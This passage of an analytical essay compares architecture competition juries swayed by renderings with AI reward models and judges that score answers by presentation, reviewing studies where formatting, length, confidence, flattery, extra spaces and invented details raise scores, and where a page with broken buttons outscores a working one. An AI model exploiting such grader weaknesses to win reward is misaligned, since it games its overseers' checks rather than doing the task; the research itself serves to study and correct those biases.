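By contrast, ACE and UIA's *Architectural Design Competitions* (2026), a joint declaration made in April by the Architects' Council of Europe and the International Union of Architects, says data "clearly show" that competition projects are cheaper and quicker than those procured in other ways. It cites two studies, one from Austria and one from Italy.

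Nikolaus Hellmayr of the Austrian chamber of architects and consulting engineers presented the Austrian study, which covers 40 competitions for buildings of about 780 to 156,000 square metres. Hellmayr's *Economic Efficiency of Architectural Competitions* reports cost reductions in 39 of them. The figures are estimates, not final costs. For each competition, the study took the floor area of an entry and worked out its construction cost from the client's own key figures, roughly as

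estimated cost = floor area × cost per square metre.

It did this for the winner, the largest entry and an entry of average size. The 39 reductions come from comparing the winner with the largest entry, so they are to be expected. This comparison shows a saving unless the winner is the largest entry or ties with it. A jury choosing at random from 20 entries would pick the largest one time in 20, so over 40 such competitions it would appear to save money in about 38.

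Comparing the winner with the average entry is fairer, and the winner was smaller in 26 of the 40 competitions. If half of all entries were below average size, choosing winners at random would produce a count at least that high about 4% of the time. But a few very large entries can raise the average, leaving more than half of the entries below it. If 55% of entries were below average, the probability would be about 13%. So juries may slightly favor smaller designs, but the evidence is weak.

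The estimated savings shrink in the same way. The winning designs would cost about €2.5 billion in total. Building the largest entries instead would add €571 million, which the study reports as a saving of 18.3%. Compared with average entries, the saving is €92 million, or 3.5%. That is still €2.3 million per competition, about five times the €440,000 average cost of running one, which would be a decent return if the estimates held.

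None of this evidence compares competitions with other ways of choosing an architect. ARCH-E's *Ein europäisches Netzwerk stärkt Qualität, Fairness und Zugänglichkeit von Architekturwettbewerben*, a press release from the project behind the study, says that competitions can be up to 18% more economical than negotiated procedures, in which a client bargains directly with selected firms. But the slides contain no negotiated projects. Hellmayr argues that a client without a competition can't compare alternatives and so must expect the maximum risk "or rely on luck". That may be a reason to want several designs, but it isn't evidence that clients who negotiate face the maximum risk.

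The sponsors also have a stake in the result. The European Union co-funds ARCH-E, the Austrian chamber leads it, and the other partners are mostly architects' organisations, along with two universities. This may explain why the press release leads with 18% rather than 3.5%, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

Measuring savings by floor area also doesn't show whether a compact plan is a good one. Hellmayr says that winning designs tend to be compact because rational plans give shorter routes and better light. But the Norwegian schools with deep classrooms were compact too, and would have scored well under a method that counts every missing square metre as a saving. The method would also miss an expensive façade or a difficult roof, because it estimates each entry's cost from its size.

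### Italian schools

The Italian study *After the Project* compares competitions with two other methods at 103 public schools. Italy's national council of architects (CNAPPC) commissioned it from the research company Cresme. The client held a design competition for 41 of the schools, gave a single contractor both the design and the construction for 30, and hired designers through an ordinary tender that weighed quality and price for 32.

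| | Competition | Design and construction together | Other design tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools studied | 41 | 30 | 32 |
| Years of design | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Years of construction | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Total years, including gaps between stages | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Rise in cost of works | 18.9% | 15.8% | 19.7% |

Schools from competitions took almost a year less than those from ordinary tenders, although they were larger on average. They were only about a month quicker than schools built under a combined contract. Costs rose by 16% to 20% under every method, with the smallest rise under the combined contract. A client whose competition-winning school goes 19% over its first estimate will naturally feel let down, but clients using the other methods saw similar increases.

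For 22 schools, the researchers could also calculate costs per square metre. The seven competition schools were initially more expensive than the other fifteen, at €2,265 against €2,108, but ended up slightly cheaper, at €2,579 against €2,623. (The report gives the initial gap as 12.6%, but its own figures give 7.4%.) The final difference depends on one school from an ordinary tender, whose cost more than doubled to €4,275 per square metre. If the averages count every school equally, as they appear to, excluding that school lowers the average for the remaining fourteen to about €2,505, making the competition schools more expensive.

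Most of the "final" costs aren't final, because only eight of the 22 schools in the cost comparison were complete by the end of 2024. Across the whole sample, builders had completed only 29 of 103. Clients chose which method to use and held competitions for bigger projects, so differences between the groups may come from the projects themselves. Cresme also selected the sample, picking 300 of almost 10,000 tenders and keeping the 103 with the richest information.

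The council had a reason to want the study. A new procurement law in 2023 favoured other methods, and the number of Italian competitions fell from about 200 a year to fewer than ten by 2025. *After the Project* (2025), the summary by ACE, the European council, says that competitions did better on time and final quality and about equally well on cost. The claim about cost is a fair reading, and more modest than the joint declaration seven months later. The claim about quality has less support, because the Italian report doesn't measure how well the schools work. Its foreword includes a question about quality, but the results cover only time and money.

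Architects who enter competitions give a less favourable account of costs. Some told Amelar (2025), in *No Contest*, that they had lost because their estimates were realistic, and that the winner's cheaper scheme cost as much or more in the end. Losing entrants aren't neutral witnesses, but the optimizer's curse predicts this pattern whenever a jury gives weight to low estimates. A consultant to several competition teams told Amelar that organisers now ask for so much technical detail that they get an illusion of rigour, and that later "many of those schemes fall apart because the research is so shallow".

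### Sydney, Tokyo and Oslo

The Sydney Opera House, famous for its cost overrun, began with a competition. In January 1957 the jury chose Jørn Utzon's design from 233 entries. His drawings showed a cluster of large white shells, but the shells had no defined geometry that engineers could use to calculate the structure. Utzon and the engineers at Ove Arup's firm tried different shapes until 1961, when Utzon found that he could make every shell a section of the same sphere. Builders could then cast the ribs from repeated moulds.

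By then construction had been under way for two years, because the state government had insisted on an early start in 1959. Builders had poured the base before the roof was designed, and later had to strengthen parts of it to carry the roof. Utzon resigned in 1966 after disputes with a new government. The client then changed the brief, giving the main hall to concerts alone and moving opera to the smaller one. The official estimate had been A$7 million, and the opening had been planned for early 1963. The building opened in October 1973 and cost A$102 million, more than fourteen times the estimate.

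The finished Sydney Opera House has the white shells on the harbour that Utzon promised, and most people think it more beautiful than the drawings, so flattering pictures don't explain much of the overrun. The jury was right about the quality it could see, but it had very little evidence on whether anyone could build the roof or at what price. The government then increased the bill by starting construction before the answer was known. Choosing a different winner would have avoided the overrun, but Sydney would have lost Utzon's building. Waiting two years to start might have avoided the overrun and kept the building.

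Tokyo's new National Stadium went wrong earlier in the process. In November 2012 a jury chose a design by Zaha Hadid, with two huge steel arches and a retractable roof, for a stadium budgeted at ¥130 billion. Within a year the client, the Japan Sport Council, had an estimate of about ¥300 billion for the design. Architects made the design smaller, but by July 2015 the estimate was still ¥252 billion, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe cancelled the project.

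Hadid's office blamed rising construction prices in Tokyo and the council's decision to bring in contractors early without making them compete on price, rather than the design. An official inquiry criticised how the council and the education ministry had managed the project. The replacement design, by Kengo Kuma with the contractor Taisei, won a second competition in December 2015 with a proposed cost of about ¥149 billion. The finished stadium cost about ¥157 billion.

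The second stadium has fewer seats and no retractable roof, so the difference of almost ¥100 billion can't be attributed solely to the jury's weakness for dramatic shapes. Even this simpler stadium cost about 20% more than the budget for the first one, which suggests that the original budget was too low for almost any design, although prices had also risen in the meantime. The arches surely added to the cost, but nobody can say how much of the ¥252 billion was due to them, because the first stadium was never built.

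The Spanish practice of Juan Herreros won the competition for a new Munch Museum in Oslo in 2009, with images of a pale, glassy tower that leans forward at the top and seems to glow. The city council halted the project in 2011 and revived it in 2013, and the museum opened in October 2021. Wavy panels of perforated aluminium cover most of the finished tower. They catch the light on some days but look grey and solid under a cloudy sky, and many people in Oslo felt that the building looked heavier than it had in the images.

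The images here resemble the misleading pictures of glass in Lyon, but there are two possible causes. The pictures may have exaggerated how transparent a glass tower would look by day, or the architects may have changed the façade during the twelve years between the competition and the opening. Probably both happened. The change needn't have been a loss, because Munch's works on paper can't stand much daylight and a tower full of them has good reason to keep the sun out. The Wexner Center shows what can happen when a gallery doesn't. In that case the competition image was misleading from the start, because it showed a glow that the galleries could never have had.

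### Famous buildings and ordinary ones

These buildings are often cited because they are famous, which makes them a bad sample. ArtsJournal relays the remark that the setbacks of celebrated architects draw attention. Suppose 5% of all buildings go badly wrong, whether or not they came from a competition. Suppose the press reports half of the failures among competition winners, because people already know the design, but only a tenth of the others. Out of 1,000 buildings of each kind, readers would hear of 25 failed competition winners and five other failures, so competition winners would seem five times as likely to fail even though competitions made no difference.

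Supporters choose their examples in the same way. Competitions' *OFFICE 52 at Carnegie Mellon* includes a notice for a book that groups the Sydney Opera House with the Vietnam Veterans Memorial and the St. Louis Arch as landmarks by architects under 40 who won open competitions, so the opera house appears on both lists. Opinion can also change. Some veterans called the Vietnam memorial a black gash of shame before it opened in 1982, and it is now one of the most admired monuments in the United States. A survey of disappointment in 1982 would have counted it as a failure. Complaints about appearance are therefore less reliable than complaints about leaks, which don't depend on taste.

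People in the field say that good entries often lose. *The evolving role of evidence-based research in healthcare facility design competitions* (Verderber, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) cites Nasar's book for the view that entries with seductive graphics win a disproportionate share of honours. It also quotes an earlier writer, Kathryn Anthony, who thought that the look of a presentation sways professional juries more than its substance. But it concedes that statistics on the best entries losing are "hard to quantify". Nobody appears to have published a count of how often winners disappoint. Such a count would need a definition of disappointment and a full list of winners.

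Even the list would be hard to compile. The architect Steven Holl told Amelar that his office had entered 170 competitions and won 38, and that clients had built about half of the winning designs. A list of finished buildings would therefore leave out many winners, including designs like Hadid's stadium that clients abandoned because of cost. If impractical designs are rarely built, the finished buildings will make juries look better than they are.

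A count would also need a comparison group of similar buildings, because competitions tend to be held for particular kinds of building. Museums often hold them, but Verderber and colleagues report that American hospital clients seldom do, partly because administrators are responsible for tight budgets and timetables and see the outcome as uncertain. If museums leak more than hospitals, competitions may not be the cause, since museum clients may want unusual shapes while hospital clients care more about keeping water out. A fair study would match buildings by type, size, budget and ambition, then check each for faults, final costs and users' complaints after a few years.

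There are enough buildings for such a study. It would need about 700 buildings in each group to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 15% one with reasonable confidence, and ARCH-E counts more than 1,000 competitions a year in Europe. The closest so far is the study of Italian schools, which included 41 competition projects, most of them still under construction when the researchers stopped collecting data.

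## Experiments that change an AI answer's presentation but not its content

Researchers test an AI grader by changing only an answer's length, formatting, confidence or flattery and having the grader score both versions. This costs far less than the equivalent test on real architecture juries, which would involve showing strong and weak pictures of the same design to different juries.

As an invented illustration, suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The right answer is ten minutes, and a wrong answer says three. Each comes in two versions, one in plain sentences and one as a list with the time in bold. A reward model gives the four answers these scores:

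| | Plain sentences | List and bold type |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes (right) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Three minutes (wrong) | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Formatting adds 0.7 points to an answer's score, while being right adds only 0.3. The right answer wins when both have the same style, but a formatted wrong answer beats a plain right one by 0.4 points. Some bonus for formatting is reasonable, since a list may be easier to follow at the stove, but it shouldn't outweigh whether the yolk comes out firm or runny.

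Changing only one thing about an answer is hard. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and a model told to lengthen an answer may also add facts. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this by repeating sentences, so the longer version contains nothing new and is certainly worse. In four of its seven tests, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) leaves the answer untouched and only adds a note before or after it. These tests separate presentation from content better than most, but they cover only a few of the ways real answers differ.

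### Five features and what people thought of them

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, a grader couldn't tell them apart by traces of rewriting alone. Four reward models and three AI judges compared the two versions, as did three people per pair.

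The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. Reward models and people differed more on length and jargon. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The reward models were close to people on flattery, but the AI judges chose the more flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

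Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Some of this disagreement comes from people disagreeing with each other. For length, the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six, fewer than the one in four expected if they had tossed coins. People's two-to-one preference for the shorter versions overall is too large to be luck, but the majority verdict on any single pair is weak evidence of which version people prefer.

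Some of the edits also changed the content. One sample answer says that exercise improves heart health, and its longer version adds that people should do at least 30 minutes a day. The instruction for making an answer vague was to cover more topics in less depth, which also changes what the answer says. List formatting comes closest to a pure change of presentation, and the reward models agreed with people most on that edit.

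The training data may explain the preference for lists. All four reward models learned from the same collection of human choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can reproduce that pattern by giving every list a small bonus. The two answers in the experiment are otherwise nearly identical, so even a small bonus decides almost every pair.

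Counting how often a grader chooses the altered version doesn't show how large a bonus the alteration earns. When two answers have the same content, a bonus of 0.01 points and a bonus of 5 points would both make the grader choose the altered version 100% of the time, but only the larger one would do much harm when the answers differ in quality. To find out whether the bonus matters, researchers have to test it against something that should count for more, such as whether the answer is right.

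### Right answers at two lengths

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with school arithmetic problems, whose results a program can check. Each problem had a wrong solution and a right one of similar length, with the wrong ones averaging 184 words and the right ones 171. A language model lengthened the right solutions to an average of 477 words without changing their results. The table shows how often each of five reward models scored the right solution above the wrong one. Four of the reward models' names include the language model that the developers started from and its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

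| Reward model | Right solution short | Right solution long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, cannot distinguish right solutions from wrong ones when they are equally long. It does well in the second column only because the right solution there is longer. On a test whose right answers tended to be long, it would score nearly as high as the best of the newer models.

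The four newer models have the opposite bias. They do worse when the right solution is long, and AllenAI's model falls almost to the level of guessing. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the old preference for length. The Norwegian school juries made a similar mistake when they chose dark classrooms to reduce heat loss. Three of the four newer models share a training method, though, so they are not four independent cases.

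A reward model can reasonably mark down a correct but long-winded solution to a simple sum, as most readers would, but it should not score that solution below a wrong one. A fairly small language model wrote the long versions, and if it sometimes introduced mistakes, the newer models are better than the table suggests.

The effect on everyday use may also be smaller than the table suggests. Fein and colleagues had the reward models pick the best of 64 ordinary solutions to each problem. A correction that removed nearly all of the link between length and score raised the share of correct picks only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Presumably the 64 solutions differed in length by much less than the gap between 171 and 477 words.

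Confidence had a larger effect. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", it beat a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually scored the confident one higher. Hedging is partly content, because it warns the reader to check the answer, so a grader that marks down hedging even when the answer is wrong is penalising a useful warning.

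The experimenters also changed the score by editing the question while keeping the answer the same. They chose questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B had the lowest rate and DeBERTa had the highest.

### Biases that nobody thought to test

Experiments that vary only length and lists can't show how other features affect the score. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to look for those other features. The language model reads a batch of answers with their scores and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models then add or remove each suggested feature, and the search keeps those that raise the reward model's score but that an AI judge rates unfavorably. The language model proposes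 variations on these, and the cycle repeats.

They applied this to Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. One strange finding began with a typo in a sampled answer. The search first tested adding spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40 points, and then repeating words, which lowered it by 0.76. Extra spacing between words raised it by 0.91. In the final version, triple spaces between all the words raised the score by 0.41 points. With that increase, the model predicted that people would choose the triple-spaced answer 60% of the time, but the AI judge chose it 3% of the time.

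Wang and colleagues found a reward-model preference for extra spaces in answers to questions about the assistant's political opinions, and in answers to most, but not all, other conversational requests. Extra spaces add no information and make an answer slightly harder to read. The preference is therefore about as clear a case of judging by appearance as one could find, although people don't find the extra spaces appealing.

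More worryingly, when users asked about plausible-sounding events that had never happened, adding invented details to the answer raised its score by 2.52 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% for the edited answer. This edit changes the content, but a grader that can't check the facts may take specific detail as a sign of knowledge.

The effect of formatting also depended on the request. Across a broad mixture of requests, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that raised the score. For how-to guides, lists raised it too, and they probably do help readers of such guides.

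A search designed to find faults can show that they exist but not how common they are. Wang and colleagues ran a final test of 17 candidate biases on new requests, and 10 held up. An AI judge decided what was undesirable, which hardly matters for triple spaces but does for some of the other candidates. One was suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider sensible advice.

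### Benchmarks that set style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) turns the comparison in the egg example into a standard test with 1,327 requests in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each request has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per request. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones.

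One example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct explanation 4.48 points. A version that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition" scored 4.47, only 0.01 lower. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
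|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall in 2024 (Skywork Llama 8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR 10.7B (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, 40M version (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In 2024, the best reward model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the hard comparisons. It did worst in mathematics and code, at 28.4% and 30.7%. It also had the most trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones in these subjects in general, so style could have more influence on its choices.

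*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a large improvement, with scores of up to 93.5% on the hard comparisons. A reward model can therefore be largely unaffected by these two kinds of style, at least on this benchmark, but many are affected. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models before trying to correct them. The models averaged 52.5% on the hard comparisons, ranging from 44.6% to 60.0%. The benchmark is still used, for example in *RightDiff* (2026).

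The gap between a model's scores on the easy and hard comparisons is better evidence of whether it ignores style than a high score on the hard ones alone. SOLAR, for example, did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, which means that it marked elaborate answers down. For Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, the model that rewarded triple spaces, the gap suggests a slight preference for elaborate answers, yet it marked down long solutions in the arithmetic experiment. One possible reason is that the short answers in RM-Bench are bare summaries, while the short arithmetic solutions already showed their working. A model could therefore prefer some explanation to none and still penalise padding.

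JudgeBiasBench covers more kinds of presentation. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, started from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For features such as length, formatting, confident tone and citations, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Other tests changed the order of the answers, claimed that most people preferred the worse one, or had the better answer open with the writer's gender or race. There are twelve tests in all, and their main measure is

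bias sensitivity = right verdicts that become wrong after the edit / right verdicts before the edit.

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right at first and 8 of those 80 wrong after the edit, its bias sensitivity is 10%. The 18 judges ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically as a judge. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B scored 11.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 35.2%. The judges were most sensitive to length, formatting and the order of the answers. Claude reversed 22.1% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer had better formatting, but only 3.1% when the worse answer had added citations.

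The measure makes the best graders look worse than they are, because it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. Any rewriting will change some close verdicts in both directions. For Claude, 384 verdicts became wrong and 291 became right, so its accuracy over all 4,504 pairs fell by only about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5, 1,087 became wrong and 118 became right, a fall of more than 21 points. For Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, the two counts were so close that chance could explain the difference.

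Zhou and colleagues used another AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard rewritten pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better. This removed pairs that the rewriting had spoiled, but it probably also removed some in which the presentation had fooled Gemini, and those would have been the hardest cases.

The graders in that study are no longer the strongest available. *BIASREDUCER* reports more recent scores, but only for reward models. Its five models judged an average of 67.0% of edited pairs correctly, which isn't comparable with the sensitivity figures. They scored 32.8% on pairs taken from real users' votes. The researchers selected those pairs because style conflicted with the user's choice, so the score doesn't mean that the models disagree with two thirds of users overall.

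### Grading with the official answer at hand

The reward models above had no official answers to compare responses with. Lin (2026, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*) gave AI judges a rubric, made up of the official answer to each question and any published marking criteria. The 24 open-ended questions came from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times.

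Lin found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher. The typical rank correlation between length and score, which would be 1 if both gave the same ranking, was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. This may overstate the length bias, because sets of longer answers did not always score higher on average. Luna's answers were about 230 characters long and Sonnet's about 520, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 out of 1. The highest-scoring set, at 0.934, had answers of about 234 characters.

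Both results can be true if longer answers usually cover more of what the question asks for and some writers use more words per point. In an invented example, a question has four points to cover. A brief writer uses 60 characters per point and a wordy writer uses 140. Each writes three answers that differ in completeness, and the judge gives marks only for the points covered.

| | One point (25%) | Two points (50%) | Four points (100%) | Average score |
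|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief writer | 60 characters | 120 characters | 240 characters | 58% |
| Wordy writer | 140 characters | 280 characters | 560 characters | 58% |

Across these six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.72, although the judge gives no credit for length. The correlation arises because each writer needs more characters to cover more points. Comparing the two writers on the same points removes this effect, and the wordy writer's answers score no higher despite being 2.3 times as long.

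Lin explains the real data in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but the study compares different writers' answers without editing them, so it can't completely rule out a length bias. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave a small bonus for length, the two averages could still be equal. Luna's scores rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while the length hardly changed. This shows that the judges responded to quality, but they could also have rewarded length. Padding Luna's answers with repeated sentences and grading them again would show whether they did.

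Even when length correlates with a difference in scores, editing the length may not change that difference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines why two versions of a Gemma judge scored the same texts differently. Of the visible features, length and style correlated most strongly with the gap. But the gap stayed the same when the researchers shortened 24 texts by about 30% while keeping every claim and number, and when they removed the hedging and emphasis.

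*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a real but small effect of answer length on scores. Two models gave answers three to four times as long when asked for detail as when asked to be brief, and their scores rose. Asking for detail also adds content, so the rise isn't necessarily a bias. Adjusting the scores of ten models for length didn't change their ranking on real-world cases and changed it only a little on standardised ones.

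The official answer was the important part of Lin's rubric. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the marking criteria but kept the official answer, and almost nothing changed. Removing the official answer as well lowered the judges' agreement from 0.89 to 0.63, where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference. Scores also rose by 0.074, and the judges' reasoning effort, which had made almost no difference before, began to matter. A judge with the official answer can check whether an answer is right, so it has less need to rely on how the answer looks.

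That would explain why Lin found no length bias where others did, but Lin didn't repeat the length comparison without the official answers. The judges were also newer than those in JudgeBiasBench, where the share of correct verdicts that length reversed ranged from 66.0% for GPT-3.5 to 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No human examiner marked the answers, so the judges' agreement doesn't prove that they were right. They passed two basic checks, giving the official answers 0.990 on average and empty answer sheets zero every time.

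Examination boards publish no official answer for essays, and the judges hardly distinguished between the six writers. The writers' essays scored within 0.04 of each other, even with criteria that defined 26 levels. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose. A competition jury is in much the same position, with a brief full of criteria and no official answer.

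## What votes and expert comparisons of AI work reward

In a public arena for comparing AI models, visitors ask their own questions and two anonymous models answer side by side. Each visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie before learning which models wrote them. These votes are closer to everyday use than most experiments, but they are harder to interpret than a test in which the experimenter edits an answer and knows exactly what changed. Two arena answers usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences decided the vote.

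### How an arena ranks models

Arenas can use the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do, but they give each language model a single strength, β, for all its answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this for compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. They turned each strength into a rating:

rating = 1000 + 400 × β / ln 10.

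The 1000 is only a reference point. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means the stronger model should win about 64% of the votes between the two.

Style control adds differences in presentation to the same regression:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …).

Δ₁ might be how much more bold text A's answer has than B's, measured in standard deviations, and γ₁ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The other terms do the same for lists, headings, length and so on. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B and uses one standard deviation more bold text on average. If that difference is associated with 19% higher odds of winning, the regression predicts that A would win only about 56% of votes if both used the same amount of bold text. A's lead would shrink from about 70 rating points to about 40.

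The regression can't estimate γ₁ from A's general tendency to use more bold, because it attributes constant differences between models to their strengths. It has to use variation between answers, such as whether A beats B more often when A's answer has more bold than usual. But a model may use more bold when its answer is better. For example, a model asked about visa rules may put each of the four conditions in bold if it knows them, but write a vague paragraph on a question it knows less about. Bold would then be correlated with winning even if voters cared only about the conditions.

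### What wins votes in the French arena

The main analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models, all from French conversations and excluding ties. Zilinskas and colleagues measured only the text on the screen when each person voted. Of the five kinds of formatting, bold type had the strongest link with winning, at 19% higher odds per standard deviation. Between two otherwise equal models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Headings, lists and emoji had weaker links, and code blocks had no detectable link.

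These figures depend heavily on which other features are in the regression. The figure for bold type is 27% when it is the only feature, 19% alongside the other formatting, and 11% once length and language are also included. Longer answers tend to have more of every feature, so the regression has to divide the credit among features that usually occur together. In the full regression, varied vocabulary has a stronger link than bold type, at 17%. Voters can only notice vocabulary by reading, so they don't seem to be reacting only to how the page looks.

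Small effects on individual votes can change a model's rank by many places because many models have similar ratings. Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The public leaderboard uses style control by default. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st there with the control and 47th without it.

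It is unclear whether the second ranking reflects quality more accurately. Models that format heavily also tend to have high ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 before the control and still 0.46 after it. Better models may also organise their answers more clearly, or the control may remove too little, perhaps because it doesn't count features such as tables. Zilinskas and colleagues argue that the votes alone can't separate a bias toward formatting from a reasonable preference for clear answers, because the ratings and the estimates of style's effect come from the same votes.

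They compared the rankings with tests of ability from outside the arena. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with a broad index of these tests. The correlation fell to 0.703 after controlling for formatting and to 0.635 with the full control. The formatting-controlled ranking correlated slightly less than the raw ranking with each of the seven tests they used, although every difference was small enough to be chance. GPT-5.3 wasn't in the broad index, so this comparison can't show whether it deserved 47th place or 1st. Tests of ability also leave out much of what people want from a chat, and a ranking can be useful without matching them.

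Bold type went with 39% higher odds of winning a vote in requests for advice and 35% higher odds in requests for summaries, where emphasis can help a reader. The link was slightly negative for translations, where bold type has little purpose. This fits the idea that voters reward useful formatting, but the translation figure rests on 2,451 votes and could easily be chance, and the requests were sorted into types by a rough keyword search. Bold type also went with 30% higher odds after a single exchange, but only 7% in longer conversations. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work, or those who keep talking may be different people with different questions.

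To settle this, an arena would have to randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the words the same. The experiments on reward models already do something similar, but without real users who wanted the answer. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. That seems right, although many readers will look only at the first one.

### Criteria recovered from OpenAI's reward models

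A reward model learns from the same kind of choices, but its preferences are stored in billions of numbers that people can't read as criteria. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the preferences of several OpenAI reward models into written criteria. A language model writes sets of criteria, and an AI judge uses each set to compare pairs of answers. The sets that bring the judge's verdicts closest to the reward model's get the highest reward, and training makes the language model write more sets like them.

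They did this for two chat reward models, one trained on judgments from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on judgments from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. In a top-scoring set of criteria for the ordinary users, relevance came first, concrete results such as code or lists second, and accuracy fourth. The set described concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and included a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise. The experts' criteria put accuracy second and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

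The ordinary users and the experts saw different questions and answers, which may explain some of the contrast between the two groups. Someone who wants ten names for a café is right to care more about getting ten names than about accuracy, so the ordinary users weren't necessarily careless.

The criteria recovered for the ordinary users' reward model reached about 76% agreement on new pairs, leaving roughly a quarter of the choices unexplained. A different list of criteria might fit just as well. In these criteria, "accuracy" means whatever the AI judge rates as accurate.

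Sodhi and colleagues repeated the exercise with a reward model for web pages. The recovered criteria gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In their example, the reward model scored a page with a stronger layout higher even though its buttons were broken. The model had learned from people's comparisons of how pages looked, which helps explain the result. Using it as the only measure of a good page would be risky.

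### Screenshots and working apps

A screenshot of an app is the closest AI counterpart to a rendering, since it can show a checkout button but not what happens when someone presses it. Unlike the building in a rendering, the app already exists and anyone can try it within seconds, but some graders look only at the screenshot. Under one grading prompt in *WebCoder* (2026), an AI judge scores a page's "functional completeness" from a single screenshot by checking whether the controls appear fully drawn, much as a juror might estimate daylight from a rendering.

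Several recent studies have compared judgments of looks with judgments of function. In *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 17 models each built 369 web apps from users' requests. An AI agent tried out each app for up to 100 steps. An AI judge then rated the app's looks from at most five screenshots, rated its usability from the record of the agent's session, and checked whether the required functions worked.

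*UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to rebuild existing apps from screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Pro's copy of an online shop looked more like the original than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but its cart didn't update correctly when a tester added items. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 coding systems full designs and checked whether each control was in the right place and responded. *WebRISE* (2026) tested whether pages built by 14 models reacted correctly to a series of actions, for example whether the total price fell when a user unticked an item.

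The table shows how closely the ranking by looks matches the ranking by function in each study, as a rank correlation calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Models or systems | Measure of looks | Measure of function | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
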